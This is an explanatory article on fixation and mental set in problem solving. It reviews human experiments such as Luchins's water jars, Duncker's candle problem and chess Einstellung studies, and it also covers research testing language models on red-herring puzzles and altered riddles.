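# Fixation effects in language models on deliberately misleading problems

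## What fixation is and how to test for it

Fixation is the failure to find a solution because a familiar or suggested one gets in the way. Psychologists have deliberately induced it in people since at least the 1940s. The classic demonstration is an exercise about jars of water that Abraham Luchins published in 1942. Since about 2023, computer scientists have also looked for fixation in large language models.

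### The water jars

The solver has three unmarked jars, A, B and C, a supply of water, and an amount to measure out. Suppose A holds 21 units, B holds 127, C holds 3, and the target is 100. Fill B. Pour from B into A until A is full, which leaves 106 in B. Then fill C from B, empty it, and fill it again. That takes away 3 units twice and leaves 100:

B − A − 2C = 127 − 21 − (2 × 3) = 100

Several more problems follow with different numbers, and B − A − 2C solves them all. A solver who notices this can stop thinking about the jars and put the numbers into the formula.

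The next problem has jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The formula still works, since 49 − 23 − 6 = 20, but it is simpler to fill A and pour off one C, which gives 23 − 3 = 20. The problem after that has jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25. Here the formula gives 76 − 28 − 6 = 42, which is wrong, and only A − C works.

Psychologists call the practice problems "set" problems, the one with two solutions a "critical" problem, and the one where the formula breaks an "extinction" problem. On a critical problem, a solver who sticks to the long method still gets the right answer. In *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) tested 81 American undergraduates. Of these, 79 got both of the first two critical problems right, but only 24 used the short method on both. Marking the answers only right or wrong would have missed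 most of this difference, so Crooks and McNeil sorted them into short, long and incorrect. On an extinction problem, sticking to the long method gives a wrong answer, so marking answers right or wrong is enough.

### Fixation and its neighbours

The jars produce a kind of fixation that psychologists call the Einstellung effect, from a German word for attitude or setting, or mental set. It means persisting with a learned method when a different one is better or is the only correct one. In a 1950 summary, Luchins and Edith Luchins described what happens when "the habit masters the individual". Psychology Software Tools, which makes software for experiments, reproduces the summary alongside its own version of the task.

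Functional fixedness is the failure to see that an object can be used for something other than its usual purpose. The standard example is Karl Duncker's candle problem, in which the solver has to mount a candle on a wall and the available items include a box with something in it. The box would make a good shelf, but people see it as a container. They need no prior training to see it this way, unlike the people Luchins trained to use his formula.

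A red herring is material in the problem itself that suggests a wrong answer. In one round of the British quiz show *Only Connect*, contestants sort sixteen words into four groups of four, and the setters choose words that seem to belong together but don't. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023) turned 618 of these puzzles into a test for language models. One puzzle includes Churchill, Marx and Castro, which look like the start of a group of historical figures, but Castro belongs with Canal Street, Chelsea and Darlinghurst, which are all gay villages.

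The lure is the specific wrong answer or method that a misleading problem invites. In that puzzle, the red herrings are the three names and the lure is the group "historical figures". The extinction problem has a lure, B − A − 2C, but no red herring, because the solver supplies the formula and nothing in the problem's wording points to it.

Insight is solving a problem by seeing it in a new way, often suddenly and after being stuck, so it is one way out of fixation. Researchers disagree about whether to define it by the mental process, the type of problem or the feeling of "aha". *Insight Is Not in the Problem* points out that the feeling can accompany wrong ideas, so it doesn't prove that someone has escaped a lure.

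### Four tests

The awkward word in the definition of fixation is "because". A wrong answer to a misleading problem does not show that the misleading part caused it; the solver may simply have been unable to do the problem. Four tests help to settle the matter:

1. The solver succeeds on a matched problem without the lure.
2. The solver succeeds less often when the lure is there.
3. The solver's errors give the lure's answer.
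4. The solver errs more when the lure is stronger.

If solvers succeed on a problem without the lure, plain inability doesn't explain their failure with it. Ellis and Reingold (2014) observe in *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* that people who attempt the extinction problem without the practice find A − C quickly. The problem is therefore not hard in itself.

The comparison is only as good as the match between the two problems, and anagrams allow a very close match. People who have to find the word HEART do worse when the letters are arranged as EARTH than as THREA. The letters and solution are the same, but only EARTH is already a word. In Ellis and Reingold's version, 60 students looked for five-letter words, with three of the letters sometimes forming a short word and sometimes a jumble. On the problems they solved, students took 15.3 seconds with the short word and 13.4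 with the jumble. Their accuracy was 51.7% with the short word and 53.8% with the jumble, a difference that could be chance. A lure can slow people down without stopping them from finding the answer, and a study that records only right and wrong answers will miss this.

Matching is harder when the lure is a famous answer. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles so that the trick disappeared. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, and the answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is three days after Friday. The two texts are almost identical, but the original is an imperfect control because a model can get it right by remembering the answer, which says little about whether it could have worked out the altered version.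 A stricter control would be the plain question of what day comes three days after Friday, without the riddle's story.

Errors that match the answer suggested by the lure distinguish fixation from ordinary difficulty. Adding red herrings to a problem usually makes it longer and more complicated, and solvers may do worse for that reason alone. In that case, their wrong answers should vary, whereas errors caused by the lure should mostly give the answer it suggests.

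Crooks and McNeil's experiment is a good model for studying the strength of the lure, because it varied the amount of practice. Different groups solved 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 set problems before the rest. The share who then solved the extinction problem was 95%, 89%, 100%, 100%, 75% and 43%, respectively. The groups were small, so the individual percentages are rough, but the drop at the end is large. Tiredness probably doesn't explain it, because the students given 40 set problems still got 98% of them right and did their last one in about 18 seconds, against 32 for students who had only one to do. The habit of using the long method appeared after much less practice than the failures did. With no practice, 76% of students used the short method on both of the first two critical problems, but after a single set problem only 22% did.

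### Two measures

Two numbers cover most of this. One is the accuracy gap:

accuracy gap = accuracy without the lure − accuracy with the lure

The other is the share of errors that are lure errors, meaning errors that give the lure's answer as opposed to any other wrong answer:

lure-error share = lure errors ÷ all errors on problems with the lure

For Crooks and McNeil's extinction problem, the gap between no practice and 40 set problems is 95 − 43 = 52 percentage points. They recorded answers to that problem only as correct or incorrect, so the lure-error share cannot be calculated.

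Fascendini and colleagues' study, published in June 2026, more or less supplies both numbers. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning mode, in which a model writes out extended working before it answers, turned off. The models averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, a gap of 34.2 points. Of the errors on the altered riddles, 90.8% came from looking for a trick where there was none. This figure classifies errors by the method behind them, which is a looser measure than counting memorised answers. For example, it would include a reply that the cowboy's horse is called Monday, though no model can have memorised that as the riddle's answer.

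Neither number is much use alone. A solver who makes two mistakes in a hundred, both of them lure errors, has a lure-error share of 100% but rarely goes wrong. A solver with a 30-point gap and widely scattered errors has a problem, but it probably isn't fixation. The share also needs to be compared with chance. On a multiple-choice question with four options, one of them the lure, someone who picks a wrong option at random will pick the lure a third of the time.

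### How a language model answers

A language model continues a text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next, and the system picks one and adds it to the text. This repeats until the answer is complete.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the strengths of the connections in a large artificial neural network. Developers set these by training. In the first stage, pre-training, they run the model over a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, gives the length of this stage as weeks or months. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer, or answers in mathematics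 and programming that a computer can check.

A model learns mostly general things from its training text, such as grammar, facts and common ways of solving problems. But when a passage appears many times in that text, the model may also memorize the passage almost exactly. Fascendini and colleagues tested for this by giving each model the first 40% of each riddle and asking it to continue. The models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles nearly word for word.

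A trained model's weights normally stay fixed during use. Its only other information comes from the prompt, which contains the question and any earlier questions and answers from the same conversation. Models can learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt without further training, a very useful ability called in-context learning. It also means that five solved jar problems in a prompt are five demonstrations of B − A − 2C.

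With reasoning mode off, a model usually starts its answer right away. With it on, the model first writes a reasoning trace, and each token of the trace becomes part of the input for the next. The model can therefore try an answer, check it against the question and drop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. Without reasoning, a model answered "sugar cube" and explained away the darkness by putting the sugar in coffee. With reasoning, a model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and correctly chose the coffee bean. This is only one example, and the report also warns that reasoning systems can produce irrelevant or repetitive working. Older experiments often used a weaker substitute, an instruction in the prompt to think step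 by step, and results don't automatically carry over between the two methods.

### Where a lure comes from

This account of how a model answers leaves three places where a lure can originate.

The lure can come from memory of the training text. The altered cowboy riddle contains no hint that a day of the week might be a horse, so a model that answers that way got the idea from the original riddle or from riddles in general. An experimenter can strengthen this kind of lure by choosing a more famous puzzle. Consistent with this, Fascendini and colleagues found that the better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to get the original right and the altered version wrong.

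A lure can also come from the text of the problem, as in the *Only Connect* puzzles. These lures still depend partly on memory, since Churchill, Marx and Castro can only mislead a solver who knows who they were. But an experimenter can replace the red herrings with harmless words and see whether performance recovers, which is hard to do with a lure stored in a model's weights.

A lure can also come from habits formed earlier in the same session, as with the jars. Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, tested this with sums on three models, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. In one condition the models first saw six equations like 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, which need adding up, and then six like 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the solver can cross out the sevens. Adding everything up still works on the second kind, so these are equivalent to critical problems. A model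 that keeps using the longer method can do so without losing accuracy, so a drop in accuracy would be a poor sign of mental set here. Testing for fixation in the strict sense requires problems on which the old method fails.

Psychologists make a similar distinction in people. *Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition* separates long-term mental sets, which come from prior knowledge and especially expertise, from short-term ones, which come from repeating a solution over a short time.

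For some purposes, models make better subjects than people. Fascendini and colleagues gave every riddle to every model ten times, each time in a fresh session, so no answer could influence the next. A person who has seen one version of a riddle can't answer the other without being influenced by the first. For classic problems, people are better subjects because researchers can exclude those who already know them. Crooks and McNeil excluded 16 students because they had already heard of Luchins's jars. A model trained on a large part of the internet has very likely encountered them too. If it writes B − A − 2C on the extinction problem, the formula may have come from the practice problems or from decades of textbooks about them. Only problems with new numbers and a new formula would show which.

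## Experiments on red herrings and mental set in people

### Luchins and the water jars

Luchins gave people five set problems, then two critical problems and then the extinction problem. More than 80% used the long method on the critical problems, and 64% failed the extinction problem. In a control group that skipped the set problems, only 5% failed it. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) gives these figures in its review of the work that led to its own experiments on chess players. The accuracy gap between the two groups on the extinction problem is 95 − 36 = 59 percentage points.

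Luchins also tested a warning by having some people write "Don't be blind" on their papers partway through the series. More than half of them then found the short method, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who got no warning, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). The phrase doesn't hint at what to look for, so most of those it helped were presumably able to find the short method all along. Many others carried on as before, and some of the schoolchildren apparently took the words as one more thing to remember.

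Accounts differ on what happened to the people who failed the extinction problem. Bilalić and McLeod write in Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One* that these people gave up and called the problem impossible. Thomas, Didierjean and Kuhn write in *It is magic! How impossible solutions prevent the discovery of obvious ones?* that Luchins allowed only two and a half minutes and that people kept retrying the old method until time ran out. Both would count as fixation. But if the time limit caused many of the failures, the 64% depends on that limit, and some people might have solved the problem with another minute or two.

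Luchins also found that children failed more often under stress. He told 98 schoolchildren that the test was timed and would affect their grades, and the experimenters remarked that they were slower than younger children. Some cried. Only three solved the extinction problem, a failure rate of 97%, compared with 58% for children who took the test without the pressure.

Psychologists have often reproduced the preference for the long method, but they have reproduced the failures less consistently. After five set problems, the number Luchins used, none of Crooks and McNeil's undergraduates failed the extinction problem. Many failures appeared only after far more practice, although Crooks and McNeil mention that Luchins had reported anecdotally that extra practice made no difference. Crooks and McNeil's groups were small, but a group with no failures would be very unlikely if the true failure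 rate after five problems were close to 64%. That well-known figure therefore seems specific to Luchins's participants and procedure.

### The candle and the box

Preis's thesis on functional fixedness describes Duncker's original candle problem, in which people had to hang three lighted candles on a door using materials that included some small boxes. Later versions generally use one candle, a book of matches and a box of tacks. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. The only difference for a control group is that the tacks start out next to the box instead of in it, and almost everyone in that group solves the problem.

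In 1952, Robert Adamson repeated three of Duncker's experiments, including the candle problem. People who got empty boxes were about twice as likely to solve it as people who got full ones. Sam Glucksberg found a similar difference in 1962, and also offered some participants up to $20 for a fast solution. When the boxes were full, participants who were offered money did worse than those who weren't. Trying harder doesn't seem to help, at least when people are trying to be fast.

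Small changes in presentation also affect how many people solve the problem. Michael Frank and Michael Ramscar gave people at Stanford a written version, and underlining the relevant objects in the text raised the share who solved it from 25% to 50%. Presumably the underlining made the box stand out as separate from the tacks.

Munoz Rubke and colleagues (2018) found that misleading knowledge of what objects are for caused impasses in simple puzzles but not in harder ones. They concluded that functional fixedness has more limited effects than psychologists had assumed. People with better intuitive physics or motor skills were less prone to it, while creativity made no difference.

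Young children don't seem to have this problem. Tim German and Margaret Anne Defeyter gave children a task that they could solve by using a box as a support. Six- and seven-year-olds took significantly longer to think of this if they had first seen the box hold things. The demonstration did not slow five-year-olds, who did better after it than both older groups. Defeyter and German (2003) later argued that children's concept of what an object is for changes profoundly between the ages of five and seven. If that is right, five-year-olds avoid the lure because they don't yet have the knowledge that creates it.

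In *Functional Fixedness in a Technologically Sparse Culture* (2005), German and Clark Barrett report functional fixedness in Shuar adolescents from Ecuadorian Amazonia, with an average age of 16. The Shuar have few manufactured objects that each do one job, so the result suggests that people don't need to grow up among such objects to develop functional fixedness.

### Misleading words

In the Remote Associates Test, which Sarnoff Mednick published in 1962, the solver must find one word that goes with three others. For "cottage", "swiss" and "cake", the answer is "cheese" (cottage cheese, Swiss cheese, cheesecake). Psychologists often use the test to measure creativity. It is also convenient for studying fixation, because an experimenter can expose people to wrong associations beforehand and see how much worse they perform.

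In *Incubation effects*, Smith and Blankenship (1989) gave people rebuses, which are puzzles that represent a phrase with words and pictures. Some of the rebuses came with misleading clues, which lowered people's success on the first attempt. Smith and Blankenship mainly wanted to know whether people recover after a break, and they proposed that a break helps because people forget the clues.

In *Chasing red herrings*, Beda and Smith (2018) ran two experiments to test whether people do worse when they remember a misleading clue better. If forgetting the clue helps, remembering it better should hurt. But someone who recalls a wrong word quickly might also reject it quickly and have more time to find the right one.

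In the first experiment, 133 psychology students memorised pairs such as cottage–hut, swiss–chocolate and cake–icing. Beda and Smith call "hut", "chocolate" and "icing" red herrings, although the students learned them before the test and the problems did not contain them. For half of the 36 problems, the students also practised recalling the pairs two more times. They then had 15 seconds to solve each problem. They solved about 43% of the problems whose pairs they had only memorised and just under 40% of those whose pairs they had also practised. The difference is small but probably not due to chance (p = 0.025). The experiment had no problems without red herrings, so the total effect of memorising them on performance is unknown.

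The second experiment did include such problems. This time 89 students learned each set of red herrings together with a photograph of a place, such as an airfield, and later saw the problem on top of either the same photograph or a new one:

- With no red herrings learned beforehand, they solved 53.9%.
- With red herrings learned and a new photograph, they solved 50.6%.
- With red herrings learned and the same photograph, they solved 45.6%.

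The gap of about 8 points between the first and last conditions is a small to medium effect (0.43 standard deviations). The 3-point gap between the first two could easily be due to chance. An airfield has nothing to do with cheese, so the photograph most likely hurt performance by reminding people of the red herrings. However, Beda and Smith had also varied the photographs in their first experiment, where it made no reliable difference. They suggest that the strong word pairs masked the effect of the photographs there, but admit that this is speculation.

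The students gave a red herring as their answer on only 1.85% of the problems in the first experiment and 0.79% in the second. They knew that "hut" doesn't go with "swiss", but they still had more trouble finding "cheese". This fixation shows up only in the comparison with problems that had no red herrings, so a researcher who relied on the lure-error share might conclude that none had taken place.

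### Experts

After forty jar problems, a student can miss a solution that takes only a simple subtraction. Experts have practiced familiar methods for years, so they might be expected to miss simple solutions even more often.

Jennifer Wiley's *Expertise as mental set* (1998) describes three experiments with an adapted Remote Associates Test, in which some items suggested a wrong answer to anyone who knew baseball. For instance, "plate" and "broken" in the set "plate, broken, shot" might make a fan think of "home", but the word that fits all three is "glass". On the misleading items, people who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, and the more they knew, the more fixated they were.

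Bilalić and colleagues object that a baseball expert is not an expert in word puzzles. Wiley designed the puzzles so that baseball knowledge, which was irrelevant to the task, would hurt performance. Bilalić and colleagues make a similar complaint about a 1995 study by Heiko Hecht and Dennis Proffitt, in which waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the water level in a tilted glass. A better-controlled replication found the reverse. To learn whether expertise makes people inflexible, researchers have to test experts in their own field.

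Chess suits these experiments because players' ratings measure their skill precisely. In an early study in 1990, Pertti Saariluoma tested two matched groups of six players. One group saw positions that contained a familiar, good solution and a less familiar, better one, and they chose the better one only 11% of the time. The other group saw almost the same positions, with one piece moved so that the familiar solution no longer worked, and they found the better one 69% of the time. But Saariluoma's players were not especially strong.

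Bilalić and colleagues tested stronger chess players, including six grandmasters. They used the smothered mate, a sequence in which a player sacrifices the queen to make an enemy piece block its own king's escape. Children learn it when they take up chess. The test position allowed a smothered mate in five moves and a less familiar checkmate in three. The players had unlimited time and were told to find the shortest win. Anyone who missed it then saw a version with one black bishop on another square, which ruled out the smothered mate but left the three-move win. Weaker players saw only this second version.

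| Players | Standard deviations above average | Found the short win with the smothered mate available | Found it with the smothered mate ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 100% | not tested |
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

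When the familiar solution was available, International Masters did about as well as Class A players did without it, Masters about as well as Class B players, and Candidate Masters as badly as Class C players. The groups in each pair are three standard deviations apart in playing strength, so the weaker player would have almost no chance in an actual game. Each group had only 6 to 11 members, so three standard deviations is a rough estimate of the effect, but the drop from 100% to 0% among the Candidate Masters is unlikely to be due to chance.

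Expert players underestimated the effect. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to another 12 experts and asked them how many players would find the shorter one. They guessed 86% of International Masters, 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters, but the actual figures were 50%, 18% and 0%.

In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, the same researchers recorded players' eye movements as they searched (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008). Players who had found the familiar solution said they were looking for a better one, but their eyes stayed on the parts of the board that belonged to the solution they already had. This group had only five players, all Candidate Masters, and none found the shorter win. Players who started with the version that ruled out the smothered mate all found it. When the researchers told players that the same win had been there in the earlier position, one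 answered, "No, it is impossible" (quoted in Scientific American).

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, explain this as a loop. A familiar feature of the position brings an idea to mind, and the idea directs the player's attention to what is relevant to it. The player therefore mostly notices things that fit the idea, which makes it seem even better. The explanation is plausible, but eye movements alone can't establish what caused what. The players may have missed the better win because they kept looking at the wrong squares, or they may have kept looking there because they had no other idea.

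Players may also have failed partly because they stopped searching too soon. In the experiment with the grandmasters, those who missed the short win searched for only 8 or 9 seconds before settling for the smothered mate. When the smothered mate was no longer possible, Candidate Masters took an average of two minutes to find the same win. Bilalić and colleagues argue that search time can't explain the failures, because players who succeeded had searched for no longer, with a median of 7 seconds for the grandmasters. But a grandmaster can see in 7 seconds what a Candidate Master may need minutes to find. The familiar solution probably both misdirected the search and cut it short.

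*The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) reports an independent test in Canada with 17 experts and 17 unrated club players. In one problem, the familiar-looking move was good but not the best, and eight players in each group chose it. Those players kept looking at the move's corner of the board to the end, while the nine experts who found a better move gradually looked away, which agrees with the earlier eye-movement results. However, Sheridan and Reingold had no matched version of the problem without the familiar move, so the results don't show how many of the eight experts would otherwise have found the best move.

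They also used three problems in which the familiar-looking move was a blunder. All of the experts and most of the novices avoided it. So the familiar move misled few players when it was plainly bad, and more when it was good enough.

Expertise gives a player the familiar solution, but with enough expertise the player can also find a better one. The grandmasters noticed the smothered mate first, like everyone else, and then found the better win within seconds. But Bilalić and McLeod mention in Scientific American that even grandmasters failed when the positions were tricky enough.

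### A magician's false solution

In most of these experiments, the lure is a by-product of something useful, such as a method that worked before or a fact about baseball. Magicians create lures on purpose, for example by letting the audience think of a wrong explanation for a trick so that people stop looking for the right one.

Thomas and Didierjean (2016), in *Magicians fix your mind*, tested the effect of a red herring with a card trick. A spectator picked one of six face-down cards, and the magician turned out to have predicted it. The secret was that all six cards were the same. Spectators who first heard the suggestion that the magician could influence their choice with his gestures were less likely to work out the secret. This is surprising because the suggestion is far-fetched. But most people recovered once the researchers explicitly ruled it out.

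Magicians believe that a good false solution keeps working even after the audience knows it is wrong. Thomas and colleagues tested this with a different trick, which Thomas performed live for 120 students, one at a time. He put the queen of clubs on top of the deck and then seemed to produce it from his back pocket. The card in his pocket was a second queen of clubs that had been there from the start. Each student saw one of three versions, with 40 students per version.

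In one version, Thomas made a clumsy show of hiding the card in his palm before he reached into his pocket. 82.5% of the students said he had palmed the card, and 12.5% found the real secret. The palming answer was reasonable, since it explained everything they had seen. In a second version, he showed that his hand was empty and made no suspicious movement, and 87.5% found the secret.

In the third version, Thomas pretended to palm the card, then stopped and opened his hand to show that it was empty. The students now knew that palming, the obvious explanation, was wrong, and only one of the 40 still proposed it. They had as much evidence against palming as the students who saw the second version, but only 60% of them found the secret, compared with 87.5% for the second version. A quarter offered no explanation.

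Thomas and colleagues think the students dropped the false solution but kept its assumption that there was only one queen of clubs, which had to travel to the pocket somehow. The trick can't be solved under that assumption. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the pattern of answers well.

The chess players showed a similar after-effect, though one would expect an earlier look at nearly the same position to help. Bilalić and colleagues found that players who had already seen the smothered mate took 78 seconds on average to find the short win once it was the only one left, while players of similar skill who had not seen the earlier position took 37 seconds.

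### How large the effects are

The accuracy gap was 100 points for the Candidate Masters, 59 for Luchins's participants, 27.5 for the magic trick, and 8 for Beda and Smith's word puzzles. In Ellis and Reingold's anagrams, the gap was about 2 points and may not have been real.

Some of this spread must come from differences in procedure and sample, but the quality of the lure probably matters too. A smothered mate is a complete, correct way to win, so a player who has found it has no sign that anything is missing. "Hut" goes with only one of the three words, so the solver can see at once that it is wrong. Sheridan and Reingold's blunders fit this idea. Luchins's extinction problem does not, because anyone who does the sum can see that the old formula has failed. Perhaps people who had just used the formula seven times were quicker to doubt their arithmetic than the formula.

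The best-supported findings are that people stick to a practised method in the jar problems, that a full box is harder to use as a shelf than an empty one, and that chess players miss better moves when a familiar good one is available. More than one research group has found each of these. The magic results and the link between fixation and memory for red herrings have much less support, since each comes from a single team in the studies described here.

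### Keeping a method that works

Researchers who study fixation mostly agree that it is usually sensible to keep a method that works. Luchins accepted that habit can be useful. Bilalić and colleagues describe fixation as the downside of a normally efficient mechanism, because looking for an alternative takes time and there may not be one. In the Scientific American article, Bilalić and McLeod give the example of peeling garlic. Once you have a technique, it would be silly to try several others for every clove.

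The people who used the long method on Luchins's critical problems still got the right answer. They made a few extra pours, but looking for a shorter method might have taken more time than it saved, so it would be harsh to count their choice as any kind of failure.

This defence is weak for the 64% who failed the extinction problem, where the old method did not work. It also fits the chess players poorly, because they were told to find the shortest win, had unlimited time, and believed they were looking for it. Some may have decided that 8 seconds was enough, which would have been reasonable if they had known the odds. But the 12 experts who guessed how others would do were wrong by 36 to 59 points, and people who underestimate the harm of a habit that badly cannot properly weigh it against the benefits.

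Still, researchers choose problems on which the habit of trusting the first good idea fails. A high failure rate on those problems doesn't show that the habit is bad, because people acquire their habits on ordinary problems, few of which are designed to mislead them. The habit could be the right policy for nearly everything a person does.

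## Insight and how people get past a wrong start

Even if trusting the first good idea is usually right, people need a way to abandon it when it fails. Psychologists have two main explanations of how they do this and get out of an impasse, the state of having run out of ideas. In Stellan Ohlsson's theory of representational change, the solver comes to see the problem differently by dropping an assumption or regrouping the parts. In MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle's theory of progress monitoring, the solver tracks whether moves bring the goal closer and looks for a new kind of move when they stop doing so.

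### Dropping an assumption

Here is a false equation in Roman numerals, made of matchsticks:

III = III + III

The task is to make III = III + III true by moving one stick, without throwing any away. The obvious first attempt is to move a stick between numerals, but the right side is 3 too large, and moving a stick from right to left closes the gap by only 2, which gives 4 = 5. Another idea is to turn the plus sign into a minus by taking its upright stick. The right side is then 3 − 3, and adding the spare stick to any of the numerals doesn't make the two sides equal.

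The solution is to lay the upright stick of the plus sign flat, so that the plus becomes an equals sign:

III = III = III

To find this, the solver has to drop the assumptions that a plus sign stays a plus sign and that an equation contains something to work out. Both assumptions come from school arithmetic and aren't in the puzzle's rules.

Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999), in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, used puzzles like this to test representational change. They argue that past experience shapes how people first see a problem, and therefore which solutions they consider, and that people get stuck when none of those works. They predicted that an assumption would be harder to drop the more of the problem it governs, so changing a number should be easier than changing a sign, and changing the form of the whole equation should be hardest.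 They also predicted that a symbol would be harder to take apart if its pieces mean nothing on their own, so X, which is made of two slanted sticks, should be harder to split than VII, which separates into V, I and I.

Twenty students in Hamburg had up to five minutes for each problem, and later met a second set of the same types. These are the median times:

| Problem | Solution | First set | Second set |
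|---|---|---|---|
| VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | 40 seconds | 33 seconds |
| I = II + II | I = III − II | 155 seconds | 38 seconds |
| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | 140 seconds | 42 seconds |
| III = III + III | III = III = III | 300 seconds (the limit) | 10 seconds |

The results for the first set were as predicted, and 38 people in Munich produced the same order with different problems. The second set is less convincing. Knoblich and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that people don't return to an assumption once they have dropped it, but they told students the answer whenever time ran out, which happened to at least half of them on III = III + III. The matching problem in the second set was IV = IV + IV, which anyone who remembered the trick could solve in 10 seconds.

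### Running out of good moves

Ormerod and MacGregor (2020), in *The complementary roles of knowledge and strategy in insight problem-solving*, object that representational change doesn't explain how people let go of an assumption. When the problem is an equation, people can still see it as they work, which presumably keeps reminding them of ordinary arithmetic. They would also need to go back to using ordinary arithmetic afterwards.

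Progress monitoring came out of work on the nine-dot problem, in which people try to join nine dots in a three-by-three square with four straight lines, without lifting the pen. Fewer than 5% solve it. The lines have to run past the edge of the square, and the traditional explanation for the failures is that people assume they must stay inside.

MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle suggested that people instead compare the dots remaining with the lines remaining. At the start, each line has to cover 2.25 dots on average. A line along one side covers three, which leaves six dots for three lines, or two each. Lines along the next two sides cover two new dots each, but the last line can reach only one of the two dots left. By this measure, the solver is on schedule until the last line and so has little reason to consider a different kind of line.

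More people solved the problem when they were given a first line that stayed inside the square than when the line crossed the imaginary boundary, which suggests that the boundary is not the main obstacle. On the progress-monitoring account, people given the inside line run out of promising moves sooner, so they start looking for alternatives earlier. In experiments with another puzzle, Ormerod, Chronicle and MacGregor found that people did worse when the starting position offered moves that seemed to make progress. With such moves available, people also failed to use visual hints about the correct first move.

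Ormerod and MacGregor then returned to matchstick problems. Among people whose problem had a solution of the form III = III = III, 4 of 32 solved a version with small numbers, and 21 of 34 solved a version that included LI (51). Ormerod and MacGregor argue that 51 was so obviously too large that people started with it, which happened to be where the correct move began. The difference is large, but each group had only one problem to solve, and the two problems may have differed in other ways that mattered.

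The explanations are more compatible than they first appear. Ormerod and MacGregor accept that prior knowledge makes some matchstick problems harder than others, and their own results confirm it. They reject the idea that people have to suppress that knowledge before they can find the answer. They think people just look for a better move. Even so, someone who turns a plus sign into an equals sign has stopped treating plus signs as fixed, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about what causes that change.

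### The feeling of getting closer

People can only monitor their progress if they have some idea of how they are doing. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, asked students to mark how close they felt to a solution every 15 seconds, on a line from "cold" to "hot". Some of the problems were school algebra. Others were insight problems, such as this one: water lilies double in area every 24 hours and take 60 days to cover a lake, so when is the lake half covered? (On day 59.)

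On algebra problems, the students' ratings climbed during the last minute before a correct answer, whereas on insight problems they hardly rose until the students reached the answer. This difference was only a tendency, with a correlation of about 0.35 between problem type and how gradually the ratings rose.

The students were also bad at predicting their own success. They expected to solve 59% of the insight problems but solved 34%, and they expected to solve 73% of the algebra problems but solved 55%. Their rankings of the insight problems by how likely they were to solve them barely correlated with their results (0.08). The whole group's success rate on each problem was a much better predictor of which problems a given student would solve (0.77).

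In 1986, Metcalfe found that when people gave the right answer to an insight problem or an anagram, their warmth (how close they felt to a solution) had usually stayed flat until the end. When they gave a wrong answer, their warmth had tended to rise gradually. People who felt they were making steady progress on those problems were therefore more likely to be wrong. This makes sense if a wrong approach involves a series of steps that each seem to help, as the first three lines do in the nine-dot problem.

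The evidence that insight comes suddenly calls for caution. Metcalfe and Wiebe left out some problems that people in earlier experiments had described as a grind, which made a sudden pattern more likely. In a later experiment, 51 people tried to explain filmed magic tricks, and their warmth ratings were no different for the solutions they attributed to insight than for the others.

### Taking a break

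Psychologists call it incubation when someone sets a problem aside and does better on returning to it. Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, combined 117 studies and found an average benefit of 0.32 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. The benefit was about twice as large for divergent thinking tasks, in which people produce many ideas instead of looking for one answer.

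A break helped more when people had already worked on the problem for longer, and less when they spent the break on a demanding task. Sio and Ormerod were surprised to find that, for word-based insight problems, doing an easy task during the break helped more than resting.

Smith and Blankenship's explanation, that people forget the misleading clues, implies that a change of scene should also help if a wrong idea becomes attached to the place where someone had it. Smith and Beda tested this in *Old Problems in New Contexts* (2019), in two experiments with 266 students in total. As in Beda and Smith's second experiment, the students first tried word problems shown over photographs they had learned alongside misleading words. They solved 42% of the problems in one experiment and 44% in the other. Other people had solved 60% of these problems in earlier tests, but this is only a rough comparison.

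The students then tried the problems again, either almost at once or two to three minutes later. They solved more of the ones they had missed if they had waited. A new photograph brought a small further improvement after the wait (about 0.2 standard deviations) but made no clear difference without it.

A rival explanation is that people keep working on the problem unconsciously during a break. Unconscious work can't explain the effect of the new photograph, because the wait was equally long with either photograph. But it could account for part of the benefit of waiting, and Smith and Beda don't claim to have ruled it out. Forgetting also seems an incomplete explanation for divergent tasks, because breaks help most on these tasks even though they have no single wrong answer to forget.

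### How far to trust an "aha"

Solutions that come with an "aha" feeling are more likely to be right than solutions people work out step by step. Carola Salvi and colleagues found this with word puzzles, anagrams, rebuses and incomplete line drawings, and Amory Danek and colleagues found it with magic tricks.

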